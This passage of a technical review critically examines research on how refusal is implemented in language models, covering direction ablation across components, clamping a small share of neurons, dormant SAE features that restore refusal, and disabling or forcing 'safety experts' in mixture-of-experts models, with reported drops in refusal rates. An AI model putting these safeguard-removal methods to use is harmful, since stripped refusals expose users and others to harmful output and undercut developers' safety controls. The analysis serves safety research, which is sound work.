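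This difference probably explains an odd result in Qwen3. Two of its feed-forward networks contribute negatively to the difference in means, yet exempting one of them from the ablation lowers compliance by about ten percentage points. If a network adds 3 to the projection for harmful prompts and 3.5 for harmless ones, it contributes −0.5 to the difference in means, but ablating the direction from its output still lowers the projection for harmful prompts by 3. A component can therefore support refusal without helping to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

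The result is compatible with Weng and colleagues' finding that chat training makes the late feed-forward networks contribute more to refusal. Siu and colleagues examined only components in the first half of the network, where attention appears to do more of the sorting.

### Does the signal occupy half of the entries?

Siu and colleagues also report that about half of the entries in an activation carry the refusal signal. They kept the largest entries of the refusal direction, by magnitude, until these made up 95% of its squared length, which took 51% to 54% of the entries. Ablating only these entries, and only in the selected components, preserved 86% to 99% of the full effect.

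That is weak evidence of concentration, because a random direction would look much the same. If a long vector's entries follow a bell curve, the largest 55% account for about 95% of its squared length. The refusal direction is only slightly more concentrated than that, although a few of its entries are unusually large.

As a control, the researchers rotated the direction at random, kept the same number of its largest entries, and found that ablating it had almost no effect. But a random rotation produces a different direction, and ablating that should have little effect with or without the smaller entries. The control therefore confirms that the direction matters, but not that refusal depends more on some entries than on others.

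Restricting the ablation reduced side effects in one model, Phi-4-Mini. Ablating the direction from all earlier components lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 22 percentage points, while ablating it only from the selected components and larger entries lowered the score by 2. In the other three models, each version lowered the score by less than 2 points.

### Switching off one neuron in a thousand

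A feed-forward network contains thousands of neurons, so a search over whole components cannot show whether a few neurons account for most of its effect on refusal. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, searched individual neurons in eight chat models from the Llama and Qwen2.5 families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. For each neuron, they computed the difference between its mean activation on harmful prompts and on harmless ones, measured at the last token of the prompt. They excluded neurons that are highly active on almost any text and kept the 0.1% with the largest differences in either direction. In Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers of 8,192 neurons, that is about 131 of 131,072 neurons. They then set these neurons to zero while the model ran and counted refusals on the 100 harmful requests of JailbreakBench.

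They ran the test twice, choosing the neurons with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in the main version and with eight of each in a smaller one.

| Model | Refusals, main version: before | After | Refusals, smaller version: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90% | 34% | 43% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84% | 47% | 58% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 34% | 89% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 86% | 18% | 73% | 12% |
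| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93% | 12% | 97% | 26% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 90% | 58% | 93% | 34% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87% | 2% | 83% | 13% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78% | 8% | 66% | 5% |

Refusals fell in every model, by more than half in six of the eight models in the main version and in all eight in the smaller one. MMLU accuracy stayed within about one point and the replies did not become repetitive, so clamping did not reduce refusals simply by breaking the models.

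The exact sizes are less reliable. Before clamping, Llama 3.2 1B refused 90% of the requests in one version and 43% in the other. Herring and colleagues attribute such gaps to the smaller set of prompts used to choose the neurons, but that choice cannot affect refusal rates before clamping. Something else must have differed, such as the prompt format or how the models generated their replies.

The fall in refusals also overstates the rise in compliance, because the researchers detected refusals by keywords. A judge model also rated how harmful the replies were, and its scores rose by an average of only 6% for the Llama models and 31% for the Qwen models. Many of the Llama models' replies seem to have dropped the refusal wording without supplying much harmful content.

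Herring and colleagues do not report the effect of clamping random neurons. Clamping a random 0.1% would probably do very little. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step in a Qwen mixture-of-experts model, and its error in predicting text rose by only 2.9%. If most neurons matter little at any given moment, a fairer comparison for the refusal neurons would be other neurons in the same layers with equally large activations.

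Most of the neurons that Herring and colleagues found lie near the end of the network. In Llama 3.2 1B, 87% of the 200 neurons with the largest activation differences were in the last three layers. But this late position is not specific to refusal, since the same procedure put 86.5% of the neurons for capital cities and 82.5% of those for subject-verb agreement in those layers. This may be because activations tend to be larger in late layers, so a ranking by raw differences would favour late neurons for any task.

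### The comparison with base models

Herring and colleagues repeated the procedure on the base version of each model and concluded that clamping has no effect on refusal there. Seven of the eight base models refused only 2% to 20% of the requests before clamping, which left little refusal to reduce. Clamping lowered the refusal rate of the eighth, Qwen2.5 72B, from 35% to 21%. This relative fall of 40% is larger than the 36% fall in the chat version of Qwen2.5 3B.

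Amplifying the neurons is more informative, because a base model that seldom refuses can still refuse more. The researchers doubled the activations of the selected neurons and asked how to pick a lock. The base models changed what they wrote about locks but did not refuse. The chat version of Llama 3.2 1B, which already refused, did so more firmly, while the chat version of Qwen2.5 3B started repeating itself. These examples come from one prompt. The selected neurons also mostly differed between a base model and its chat version, which makes it harder to tell whether fine-tuning reuses older neurons.

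### What a single neuron adds

A neuron affects the rest of the network through its output as well as its activation. The output of a feed-forward network is

*a*₁*w*₁ + *a*₂*w*₂ + … + *aₙwₙ*,

where *aⱼ* is the activation of neuron *j*, which changes with the text, and *wⱼ* is its output vector, which does not. Clamping neuron *j* to zero therefore subtracts *aⱼwⱼ* from the residual stream. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, work done at Anthropic, call a neuron "a context-gated steering vector" for this reason. They selected neurons in open models by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. Used for steering, the output vectors changed behaviour about as well as vectors from methods that need training.

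The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), gives a reason to examine a neuron's outputs. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates both for the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for the author of the Gospel of John. These contexts have little in common, but in both the neuron adds the name "John". Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

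Neuron *j*, with activation *aⱼ* and output vector *wⱼ*, changes the projection onto the refusal direction *r̂* by *aⱼ*(*r̂* · *wⱼ*). If the activation is 4 and *r̂* · *wⱼ* is 0.5, the neuron adds 2. If *wⱼ* is orthogonal to *r̂*, the neuron adds nothing along *r̂*, however active it is on harmful prompts. A search based on activations alone would not distinguish these cases.

For this reason, one of Herring and colleagues' conclusions goes beyond their data. They write that the refusal direction decomposes into fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in the feed-forward networks. They measured activations and behaviour, but not how far the neurons' output vectors point along a refusal direction. Researchers also usually extract that direction from the middle layers, and most of the neurons the study located are in later layers, so those neurons cannot have produced it there. They may instead respond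 to the direction and make the wording of a refusal more likely.

Steering with a neuron's output vector would only partly test this. If adding the vector makes a model refuse, the vector is sufficient for refusal in the loose sense, but the neuron it came from could still be inactive on most requests the model refuses.

### Why 0.1% and 28% to 48% do not conflict

The 0.1% and the 28% to 48% can both be correct for the same mechanism, because the first is a share of neurons and the second is a share of components. For example, a model might have 20 feed-forward networks of 5,000 neurons each, with 100 neurons responsible for refusal, ten in each of ten feed-forward networks. Those neurons would be 0.1% of all 100,000 neurons but would sit in 50% of the components.

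The experiments also differ because Siu and colleagues removed only one direction from a component's output, whereas Herring and colleagues removed a neuron's entire contribution. Siu and colleagues took their components from before the middle of the network, and most of the neurons whose positions Herring and colleagues report are near its end. The percentages also have different denominators. Siu and colleagues counted only the components before their chosen layer, so their percentages would be lower as shares of the whole network.

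Neither percentage measures how large the mechanism is. Herring and colleagues fixed 0.1% in advance because it worked reliably across models, and did not look for the smallest sufficient set. The 28% to 48% figure depends on the five-point stopping rule. The two teams also tested different models, so nobody knows whether the late neurons found in one experiment respond to the output of the early components found in the other.

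### Parts that back each other up

Many searches, including those that silence individual heads, alter one part of a model at a time and check whether its behaviour changes. This works badly when the network has backup, for example if two parts can each contribute to refusal.

| Parts ablated | If either part suffices | If refusal needs both parts |
|---|---|---|
| None | Refuses | Refuses |
| A only | Refuses | Answers |
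| B only | Refuses | Answers |
| A and B | Answers | Answers |

When either of two parts is enough to produce refusal, only ablating both shows that refusal depends on the pair. Gemma's 27 contributions form 351 pairs and more than 134 million possible sets, so Siu and colleagues used a stepwise search rather than testing every set.

In the simplest case of backup, A and B are both active on every harmful request. Backup is harder to detect if B becomes active only when A is inactive. A search that compares activations on harmful and harmless prompts would then overlook B, because B is inactive on both. The refusals that remained after Herring and colleagues clamped the neurons they had selected could have come from dormant neurons of this kind, or from neurons that narrowly missed the 0.1% cut-off.

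The search by Siu and colleagues handles simple backup better because it begins with the direction ablated from many components at once. If A could cause refusal alone, exempting A from the ablation would bring refusals back. Exempting any one component at the start of the compliance tests changed almost nothing, so no single component could restore refusal by writing along the direction. Siu and colleagues call this redundancy, but it differs from the kind in the table. The same result would occur if refusal required contributions from many components to add up to a threshold.

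They also describe Qwen3 and Mistral Small as more redundant, because ablating the direction from the excluded components had some effect in these models. But if the selected components acted as a backup that could sustain refusal without the excluded ones, this ablation should have changed nothing. The 34.6% compliance in Qwen3 suggests that some refusals need contributions from both groups, unless the model would have answered those requests anyway.

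### Leaving out the best layer

Another way to look for backup is to ablate refusal everywhere except the layer that seems most important. In Llama 3.1 8B, ablating a single refusal direction, taken from the layer where it works best, throughout the network gave 97% compliance on 100 harmful requests. Ablating each layer's own difference in means at that layer also gave 97%, and doing this at every layer except the best one gave 98%.

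These results are weak evidence that refusal has copies in many layers. The differences in means of neighbouring layers usually point in similar directions, so the ablation at the following layer removes most of what the skipped layer lets through. The refusal signal was therefore exposed for only about one layer. The test shows that the ablation works without the best layer, but not whether the unaltered model needs that layer. Testing that would require leaving the signal intact in a range of layers and removing it elsewhere.

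### Features that wake up when others are gone

Prakash, Yeo and colleagues (2026) give more direct evidence of backup in *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't*. They used sparse autoencoders to study Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B on 861 harmful requests. For each request, they collected the features whose directions were most similar to the refusal direction, then discarded those whose ablation hardly changed the probability that the reply would begin with "I". Across all requests, this left 2,538 different features in Gemma and 110 in Llama. Ablating them produced compliance rates of 33% in Gemma and 70% in Llama. Ablating equal numbers of randomly chosen active features changed refusal to compliance on five requests in Gemma and none in Llama.

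The researchers then checked whether the features were active on the requests for which they seemed to matter, and found that 1,656 of Gemma's features and 77 of Llama's had an activation of zero. When they left these features out of the ablation, the number of requests that the models answered fell from about 280 to 103 in Gemma and from about 600 to 372 in Llama, even though ablating a feature whose activation is already zero should do nothing.

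Prakash and colleagues infer that ablating the active features causes dormant ones to switch on and restore the refusal, which researchers call the hydra effect. The inference is sound about the features, since a feature that stayed at zero could not have made a difference. It is less certain that the network itself contains a backup. An autoencoder is trained on ordinary activations, and ablation creates unusual ones, so the autoencoder may use a different feature to represent the same refusal signal if the first ablation only partly removed it. The dormant feature would then not be evidence of a separate backup.

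After the ablation, 74% of Llama's dormant features became active on the fixed tokens that surround the conversation, and about 97% of those did so on the marker that opens the text. That marker precedes the request, so these features cannot be detecting that the request is harmful. They respond to the ablation, and may affect refusal only because later tokens copy information from the marker.

The evidence from Gemma is better. The dormant features in Gemma became active on a wider range of tokens, and the opening marker accounted for only 16%. When the researchers raised these features on the marker and asked about the benefits of meditation, Gemma called meditation potentially harmful, and at higher values it refused to answer. The same change in Llama produced little more than stray uses of the word "no". Some effect in Gemma was to be expected, because the researchers had chosen the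 features for their similarity to the refusal direction, but the result does confirm that these features can cause refusals.

### Backup or a chain of steps?

Two groups of features can also depend on each other without being backups. To find features related to the ones they already had, Prakash and colleagues used a factorisation machine, a statistical model that takes account of pairs. It predicts whether a prompt is harmful from

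*w*₀ + Σᵢ *wᵢxᵢ* + Σᵢ<ⱼ (*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*)*xᵢxⱼ*,

where *xᵢ* is the activation of feature *i*, *wᵢ* is its individual weight, and *vᵢ* is a short vector that determines how it combines with other features. The last sum lets the effect of one feature depend on whether another is active. The researchers added the features whose vectors most resembled those of the original group.

In Llama, ablating only the added features removed refusal on 330 of 372 requests. It also switched off an average of 12% of the active features in the original group and weakened the rest by 81%. The two groups look more like successive steps of one process than backups for each other, because a backup would have kept the model refusing. In Gemma, ablating only the added features removed refusal on just eight requests and barely affected the original group.

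Prakash and colleagues take the success of the factorisation machine as evidence that refusal features interact. Ablating the features found with a linear probe, which has no terms for pairs of features, worked on only 101 requests in Llama. But the researchers ranked the probe's features by their weights, and the factorisation machine's by their similarity to features that already worked. This gave the factorisation machine an advantage, so the comparison does not isolate the value of the interactions.

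The experiments cover two models, and the individual features may not be reproducible. Prakash and colleagues cite a finding that autoencoders trained on the same data from different starting points share only about 30% of their features. Measuring how strongly the later layers' activations project onto the refusal direction after the first ablation would avoid this problem. A recovery in the projection would mean that the network is restoring the signal. If the projection stays low while new features switch on, the apparent backup may be a product of the autoencoder.

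## How are safety experts found and switched off?

In a mixture-of-experts model, part of each layer is divided into separate pieces called experts. Researchers can count how often the router chooses an expert when the model refuses, prevent the router from choosing it, and then count how often the model still refuses. Three research teams have done this and reported that a small share of a model's experts has a large effect on refusal.

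### How the router chooses experts

Let *h* be the vector that enters the layer for one token. The router multiplies it by a matrix *W*, which gives every expert a score, *z* = *Wh*. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ).

The router then picks the *k* experts with the highest values, and the layer adds up their outputs:

output = Σ *w*ᵢ Expertᵢ(*h*),

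where the sum covers the chosen experts and *w*ᵢ is *p*ᵢ divided by the total for those experts, so that the weights add up to one.

Suppose a layer has four experts, A to D, with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, and the router picks the top two. Softmax converts the scores to 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. The values for A and B are then rescaled to sum to 1, so the output is 0.73 times A's output plus 0.27 times B's. Real layers have more experts. GPT-OSS-20B uses 4 of 32 per layer, Qwen3-30B-A3B uses 8 of 128, and Mixtral, an older model, uses 2 of 8.

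### What the router's choices reveal

Switching off one expert probably removes several unrelated functions, because experts are only partly specialized by subject. For each expert, *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) identified the 20 sparse autoencoder features that best predict whether the router will choose it, then grouped those features by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 in one group. In GPT-OSS-20B, the average was 11.3 groups, compared with about 16.6 if the features had been assigned at random.

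Lasy and colleagues suggest that training encourages this mixture. Routers tend to send most tokens to a few experts, so developers add a penalty for uneven use. If a training batch covers only a few subjects, the penalty pushes tokens on the same subject towards different experts. Ordinary training doesn't reserve an expert for refusals, although some developers build models with experts that are meant to be removable.

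*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) points out that the router's scores depend only on the vector *h*, so what a layer's activations encode determines which experts it uses. If harmful prompts produce distinctive activations, the router will favour some experts on those prompts, whether or not those experts play any part in handling harm. A difference in selection counts is therefore only correlational evidence, like a successful probe, and does not show that the expert affects refusal.

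Routing also depends more on what a request is about than on how the model responds. In *RARE*, Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) gave three models the same harmful request followed by either a refusal or a compliant reply. The two versions shared more experts than refusals of two different requests did. The researchers also altered coding and translation requests to induce refusals. On a scale where zero means identical routing, this changed the routing by only 0.03 for coding and 0.01 for translation, much less than switching between the two tasks did. Harmful and harmless requests with matching topics and structure differed by 0.10, and randomly paired requests by about 0.23.

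Averages over all experts can hide a large change in a few, so these results do not rule out safety experts. They do imply that if the topic varies, a search for safety experts will tend to find topic experts. Some evidence also suggests that routing matters for safety. *SafeMoE*, a method for fine-tuning these models without weakening their safeguards, is based on the finding that fine-tuning substantially changes which experts process harmful requests.

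### Two replies to the same request

Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*, kept the topic fixed. Their method, SteerMoE, uses harmful questions from BeaverTails, a public collection of questions and answers with human safety labels. They paired each question with a stock refusal in one version and with the collection's harmful answer in the other, ran both versions through the model, and recorded the router's choices for every token of the reply. An expert's score is

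Δ = share of refusal tokens that use the expert − share of harmful-answer tokens that use it.

If the router chooses an expert for 30 of 100 tokens in the refusals and 5 of 100 tokens in the harmful answers, the expert's Δ is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. The researchers call the experts with the most positive scores safe experts and those with the most negative scores unsafe experts.

They use a difference because a ratio exaggerates the importance of rarely used experts. If the router chooses an expert 50 times in 100,000 tokens in one set and once in 100,000 in the other, the ratio is 50 but the difference is about 0.0005. They checked this choice on another behaviour, in which the model answers from a supplied document instead of from memory. Switching off 500 experts ranked by difference raised accuracy from 81% to 97%, while ranking by the logarithm of the odds ratio raised it only to 82%.

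Pairing the replies rules out the question's topic as an explanation, but not the reply's wording. All the refusals came from a list of 12 stock sentences. In Qwen3, the single token "Sorry" activated 45 of the 50 highest-ranked safe experts, so some of them may respond to apologies in general. The location of the experts counts against this explanation, because those with the largest differences were mostly in the middle layers, whereas earlier research had found specialisation in vocabulary mainly in the early and late layers.

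Fayyaz and colleagues switch an expert off by setting its score slightly below the lowest in the layer, and force one on by setting its score slightly above the highest. They apply the change to every token. In the four-expert example, forcing D on would give A and D about half the weight each and exclude B.

The team tested six models on 11 benchmarks covering safety and the use of supplied documents. For safety, they measured the share of replies that Llama Guard 3 labelled safe, so a harmless answer counted as much as a refusal. The largest improvement was in Qwen3, where the share rose 20 percentage points, from 7% to 27%, on requests disguised to get past safeguards. When the team steered in the unsafe direction, the largest fall on undisguised requests was 41 points, from 66% to 25% in Mixtral.

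Both figures came from forcing experts on, so neither measures the effect of switching them off. In the two GPT-OSS models, the researchers lowered safety only by switching experts off, and the effects were smaller. On three sets of undisguised harmful requests, the share of safe replies fell from 100% to between 80% and 92% in the 120-billion-parameter model, and by at most three percentage points in the 20-billion-parameter one. Switching off experts identified from English text also made replies less safe in other languages. In the larger model, the share of safe replies fell from 99.7% to 94.3% in English and from 99.4% to 87.9% in Thai.

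Fayyaz and colleagues consider switching experts off more reliable than forcing them on. An expert connected with refusal is normally active on only some tokens, and forcing it on makes it process all of them. Switching it off makes a difference only where the router would have chosen it. In Qwen3, fluency declined much sooner as they forced more experts on than as they switched more off. The two headline figures come from forcing experts on, the more disruptive intervention.

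Forcing safe experts on did not cause over-refusal. The models answered all 100 harmless instructions in a set by Zheng and colleagues that uses misleading verbs. But adding a refusal direction readily makes models refuse harmless requests. The safe experts may strengthen a refusal that something else has started, or the intervention may have been too weak to start one.

### Experts that appear in every sample

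An expert's rank can depend on which prompts are in the sample. *SAFEx* therefore draws several samples of harmful requests, ranks the experts in each by how often the router chooses them, and keeps only those near the top in every sample.

They repeated this for harmless requests and for harmful requests reworded to get past refusals. They then defined two groups of experts. Those consistently near the top for both plain and reworded harmful requests supposedly detect harmful content, while those near the top only for the plain requests supposedly control the response. They reasoned that both sets are harmful, but the model refuses the plain requests more often. This proposed split resembles the separation between recognising harm and refusing in models without experts.

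To test the second group, the researchers prevented the router from choosing its members and measured refusals of harmful requests.

| Model | Experts disabled | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 93.6% | 71.6% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 | 87.4% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE 16B | 5 | 85.2% | 64.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 | 70.8% | 51.2% |

The 12 experts are about 0.2% of Qwen3's 6,144. Switching them off has a large effect for such a small group, and the conference version of *SAFEx* concludes that safety behaviour is "highly concentrated". But about three quarters of Qwen3's refusals remained (the necessity score is 1 − 71.6/93.6 = 0.24). Either most refusals do not depend on these experts, or other parts of the network took over.

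The evidence for the detection group is weaker because neither definition uses the harmless requests. An expert that processes 40% of the tokens in any text could rank near the top for both kinds of harmful request and count as a detector of harm, even though its SteerMoE score would be zero. The researchers also observed that the experts used most on harmless requests resembled those used most on plain harmful ones.

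Linear probes distinguished harmful from harmless prompts better when given the outputs of detection experts than when given those of five randomly chosen experts nearby. However, an expert that processes many tokens in every prompt may give a probe more information, so it would be fairer to compare the detection experts with others that process a similar number of tokens.

The definition of the control group has a similar weakness, since rewording a request changes its length and style as well as the model's response. An expert could belong to this group because it responds to short, direct requests. Disabling the group reduces refusals, but this does not establish that its members have the role the researchers assign to them.

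### Refusals of politically sensitive questions

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has many more experts, with 256 in each of its 58 mixture-of-experts layers. In each layer, the router chooses eight experts for each token. *Mixture of Tunable Experts* (Dahlke, Klagges and colleagues, 2025) tested R1 on 756 questions of the form "What happened", followed by a time and a place. R1 refused some, answered others immediately, and reasoned before answering the rest. The researchers counted how often each expert processed the tokens of a question, averaged the counts for each type of response, and looked for experts with much higher counts on the refused questions.

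Switching off the ten highest-ranked experts, 0.07% of the 14,848 in total, led R1 to answer about 40% of the questions it had refused. It did not refuse any questions it had previously answered. On a separate set of 1,360 prompts about sensitive topics, it answered 52% of those it had previously refused. Forcing the ten experts on had a weaker effect, leading R1 to refuse about 10% of the questions it had previously answered without reasoning.

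Dahlke and colleagues conclude that the experts correspond to refusal in general, but their prompts support a narrower conclusion. The clearest group of refused questions concerned places and events in China, and the larger set came from a collection of topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. The ten experts could therefore partly represent this subject. Switching them off could then reduce refusals by making R1 worse at recognising the subject, even if the experts play no part in refusing phishing requests. Testing them on ordinary harmful requests would help distinguish the two explanations.

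When a model stops refusing, its answer is also not always a good one. R1 normally refused to say what had happened at the Berlin Wall "yesterday". With the ten experts switched off, it replied that the wall had fallen in 1989.

### What else changes when an expert is missing

Switching off an expert also changes what the remaining experts contribute. In the four-expert example, disabling A with the SteerMoE or *SAFEx* method makes the router choose B and C, so the output changes from 0.73A + 0.27B to 0.73B + 0.27C. If the model then refuses less, the cause could be the loss of A, the addition of C, or the larger weight on B. If it refuses just as often, C may be doing the same job as A. Fayyaz and colleagues expect such substitution to be common, because training a model to use its experts evenly prepares it to work with different ones.

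When R1's router chose one of the ten experts, Dahlke and colleagues set that expert's weight to zero and scaled up the weights of the other chosen experts, without adding a replacement. In the example, this leaves only B, with a weight of 1. The remaining weights change less in R1, which uses eight experts at a time. If all eight had equal weights, removing one would raise the others from 0.125 to 0.143.

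At the other extreme, Mixtral uses only two experts per token, so replacing one changes half of a layer's expert computation for that token. In *MASCing*, te Lintelo, Wu and colleagues (2026) adjusted router scores in seven models to make them safer. Mixtral and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, the only two that use two experts per token, lost the most accuracy on general tests. The large effects in Mixtral, including the 41-point fall, are therefore especially hard to attribute to the particular experts the researchers selected.

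Disabling an expert can also change which experts later layers use, because their routers receive different vectors once an earlier layer's output changes. An early expert could affect refusal mainly by changing these later choices. Researchers could estimate the size of this effect by recording the later routers' choices before and after disabling an expert.

Counting the router's choices can also miss relevant parts of the model. The router does not control attention modules or shared experts, which process every token. R1 has one shared expert in each of its mixture-of-experts layers. Te Lintelo and colleagues point out that counts also miss an expert that always ranks just below the cut-off. In a model that uses eight experts per token, an expert that ranks ninth on every harmful request has a count of zero, yet it becomes active as soon as one of the eight is disabled.

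### Ruling out general damage

Switching off experts, like other edits, can damage the model in a way that looks like a loss of refusal. The three teams used different controls to rule this out.

| Study | Other experts altered for comparison | Test for unwanted refusals | Test of general quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fayyaz and colleagues | Random and lowest-ranked experts, in one model | 100 harmless instructions | Fluency of replies to harmless prompts |
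| *SAFEx* | No random experts; a selection made without repeated sampling | None reported | None reported |
| Dahlke and colleagues | One random set of ten | Questions that R1 had answered | MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversations |

Quality tests make severe damage unlikely in two of the studies. Fluency stayed at 96% or higher in the six SteerMoE models, and R1's scores on MT-Bench were about the same or higher with the ten experts off. But fluent models can still lose some ability. The models that te Lintelo and colleagues made safer lost an average of 3.8 percentage points on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction following.

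*SAFEx* includes a comparison that partly substitutes for a random control. Without repeated sampling, its method selected 15 experts in Qwen3, and disabling them lowered refusals by 7 points. Disabling the 12 stable experts lowered refusals by 22 points, so the number of disabled experts cannot explain the larger fall. But both sets consist of frequently used experts, so the comparison does not show how much refusals would fall if the researchers disabled experts unrelated to safety.

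The random control for SteerMoE is weaker evidence than it appears. In GPT-OSS-120B, altering 100 random experts left all 50 replies to harmful requests safe in each of three attempts, and altering the 100 lowest-ranked experts did the same. The paper compares these results with 0% safe replies when the selected experts were altered, but that 0% matches a test in which the researchers also changed the prompts. When they changed only the routing, the main results show 90% safe replies for this model on 50 requests from the same collection. The relevant comparison therefore seems to be 90% against 100%, a difference of five replies.

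In R1, switching off the ten selected experts turned about 40% of refusals into answers, compared with about 9% for ten random experts. The selected experts may have had a larger effect simply because they processed more tokens. An average expert in R1 processes about 3% of tokens, so switching off a random one usually changes little. Switching off random experts that the router chooses as often as the selected ten would test whether the number of tokens processed explains the difference.

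te Lintelo and colleagues ran a more demanding control. They raised the scores of some experts and lowered those of others, then applied the same adjustments to different experts. With the original adjustments, Qwen3 got through 89.2% of adversarial conversations without a harmful reply, compared with 47.2% unaltered. When they moved the adjustments to other experts in the same layers, the figure was 45.7%. For this intervention, the choice of experts clearly mattered.

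A second test shows that the layer matters too. The team adjusted Phi-3.5-MoE to withhold personal opinions on political questions, and the share of questions on which it took no position rose from 34.3% to 78.1%. Moving the adjustments to random experts anywhere in the model removed the effect, but moving them to random experts in the same layers still gave 58.9%. More than half of the effect therefore did not depend on which experts in those layers were adjusted. The random controls for SteerMoE and R1 could have missed a similar effect, because neither team reports drawing the random experts from the same layers as the selected ones.

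## Do safety experts produce the refusal?

The router may select an expert more often on harmful requests because of their topic, or because earlier layers have already computed a sign of harm, whether or not the expert helps produce the refusal. Switching the expert off does not show whether it does, because this also changes what the other experts contribute. In *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Marbut, Wheeler and Olson instead left the router unchanged and tested whether the experts' outputs contain directions that control refusal.

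### Steering by one expert's output

The team tested GPT-OSS-20B, Mixtral 8x7B and OLMoE, a small open model that uses 8 of 64 experts per layer. GPT-OSS-20B normally reasons in writing before it replies, but here it had to reply directly. Each model ran with no system prompt, with a short instruction to refuse harmful requests, and with the longer Llama 2 system prompt.

For comparison, the researchers first steered the whole residual stream. They computed a difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts and subtracted it at one layer. This vector combines the outputs of the layer's experts with those of its attention module and every earlier layer. To isolate a single expert *e*, they made it process every token, including tokens that the router would have sent elsewhere, and computed

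*v*ₑ = average output of *e* on harmful prompts − average output of *e* on harmless prompts.

They then subtracted *v*ₑ from the layer's output in proportion to the router's probability for the expert. In a second version, they subtracted the vectors of all the experts the router had chosen in that layer, each weighted by its probability.

Both versions came in a fixed and a free form. The fixed form had to use the layer and token position where whole-stream steering worked best, while the free form could use any layer. In the single-expert version, the fixed search considered every expert in its layer, but the free search considered only safety experts, the experts whose routing frequency differed most between harmful and harmless prompts.

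### Subtracting the unsteered baseline

Whole-stream steering raised compliance on 100 harmful requests to between 66% and 94%. Marbut and colleagues report each expert-level result as a percentage of that rate. Both free methods averaged 78% of it, while the fixed methods averaged 54% with one expert and 61% with all the chosen experts.

These percentages include requests that the model answers without any steering. In Mixtral without a system prompt, the fixed single-expert method scored 49%. Whole-stream compliance was 92%, so the model complied with 0.49 × 92%, or about 45%, of the requests. But the unsteered model already complied with 46%, so the method did not raise compliance at all. A better measure compares the increases:

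net recovery = (expert-level rate − unsteered rate) / (whole-stream rate − unsteered rate).

The table applies this formula to the fixed single-expert method.

| Model and system prompt | Unsteered compliance | Whole-stream steering | Fixed single expert | Published recovery | Net recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, none | 10% | 94% | 65% | 69% | 65% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, short | 0% | 66% | 35% | 53% | 53% |
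| GPT-OSS-20B, long | 0% | 83% | 13% | 16% | 16% |
| Mixtral, none | 46% | 92% | 45% | 49% | −2% |
| Mixtral, short | 8% | 77% | 7% | 9% | −2% |
| Mixtral, long | 6% | 77% | 1% | 1% | −7% |
| OLMoE, none | 64% | 90% | 87% | 97% | 90% |
| OLMoE, short | 35% | 94% | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| OLMoE, long | 52% | 93% | 88% | 95% | 89% |

With the correction, the free methods average about 73% with one expert and 72% with all the chosen experts, and the fixed methods average 45% and 48%. The finding that one expert's output can supply a powerful steering direction therefore still holds, and the gap between free and fixed methods widens.

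But the results behind the averages varied widely between models. The fixed single-expert method recovered about 45% of the increase in GPT-OSS-20B, none of it in Mixtral, and 93% in OLMoE. In OLMoE it did better than the free method, which recovered 78%. The free method could do worse because it had more layers to choose from but fewer experts in each.

The search was also unreliable. The free all-expert search included the fixed location among its candidates, so it should have done at least as well as the fixed version. But in GPT-OSS-20B without a system prompt, it reached 59% compliance, compared with 82% for the fixed version. The researchers chose between the final candidates using only 25 prompts, which probably explains why the better candidate wasn't chosen. Differences of 20 points between individual results are therefore weak evidence.

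The correction most affects the claim about safety prompts. By the published measure, the two fixed methods averaged 76% without a system prompt and 49% with one (the paper reports 46%, but the figures in its table average 49%). Net recovery falls only from 55% to about 42%, so the prompts' apparent effect is about half as large.

Mixtral accounts for much of the difference. When a safety prompt is present, its published average across the two fixed methods drops from 59% to 13%, but its net recovery drops only from 17% to 4%, because there was little recovery to weaken. Net recovery barely changes for OLMoE, from 74% to 72%, and falls substantially only for GPT-OSS-20B, from 75% to 48%.

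### Refusals that became non-answers

The fixed single-expert method made Mixtral refuse less often, but it did not make the model answer more requests in full. A GPT-4o judge sorted the replies into refusals, full answers and non-answers, which include incoherent text and replies that avoid the request without declining it. Across the three system prompts, the method lowered refusals from 80% to 48%, while full answers went from 20% to 18%. With the method applied, 35% of replies were non-answers.

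In GPT-OSS-20B, the same method left fewer refusals than whole-stream steering (3% compared with 9%) but produced many more non-answers (59% compared with 10%). The lower refusal rate is therefore not enough to show that one expert works better than the whole stream.

Many non-answers contained stray reasoning about the request and how the model might respond. Marbut and colleagues suspect that refusal and chat formatting become entangled because developers usually teach both in the same stage of training. Alternatively, the steering may simply have damaged the model. As steering strength increased, replies switched between full answers and non-answers with no steady trend. In GPT-OSS-20B, combining two of the best expert vectors produced compliance of 5% or less, far below the rate with one vector alone.

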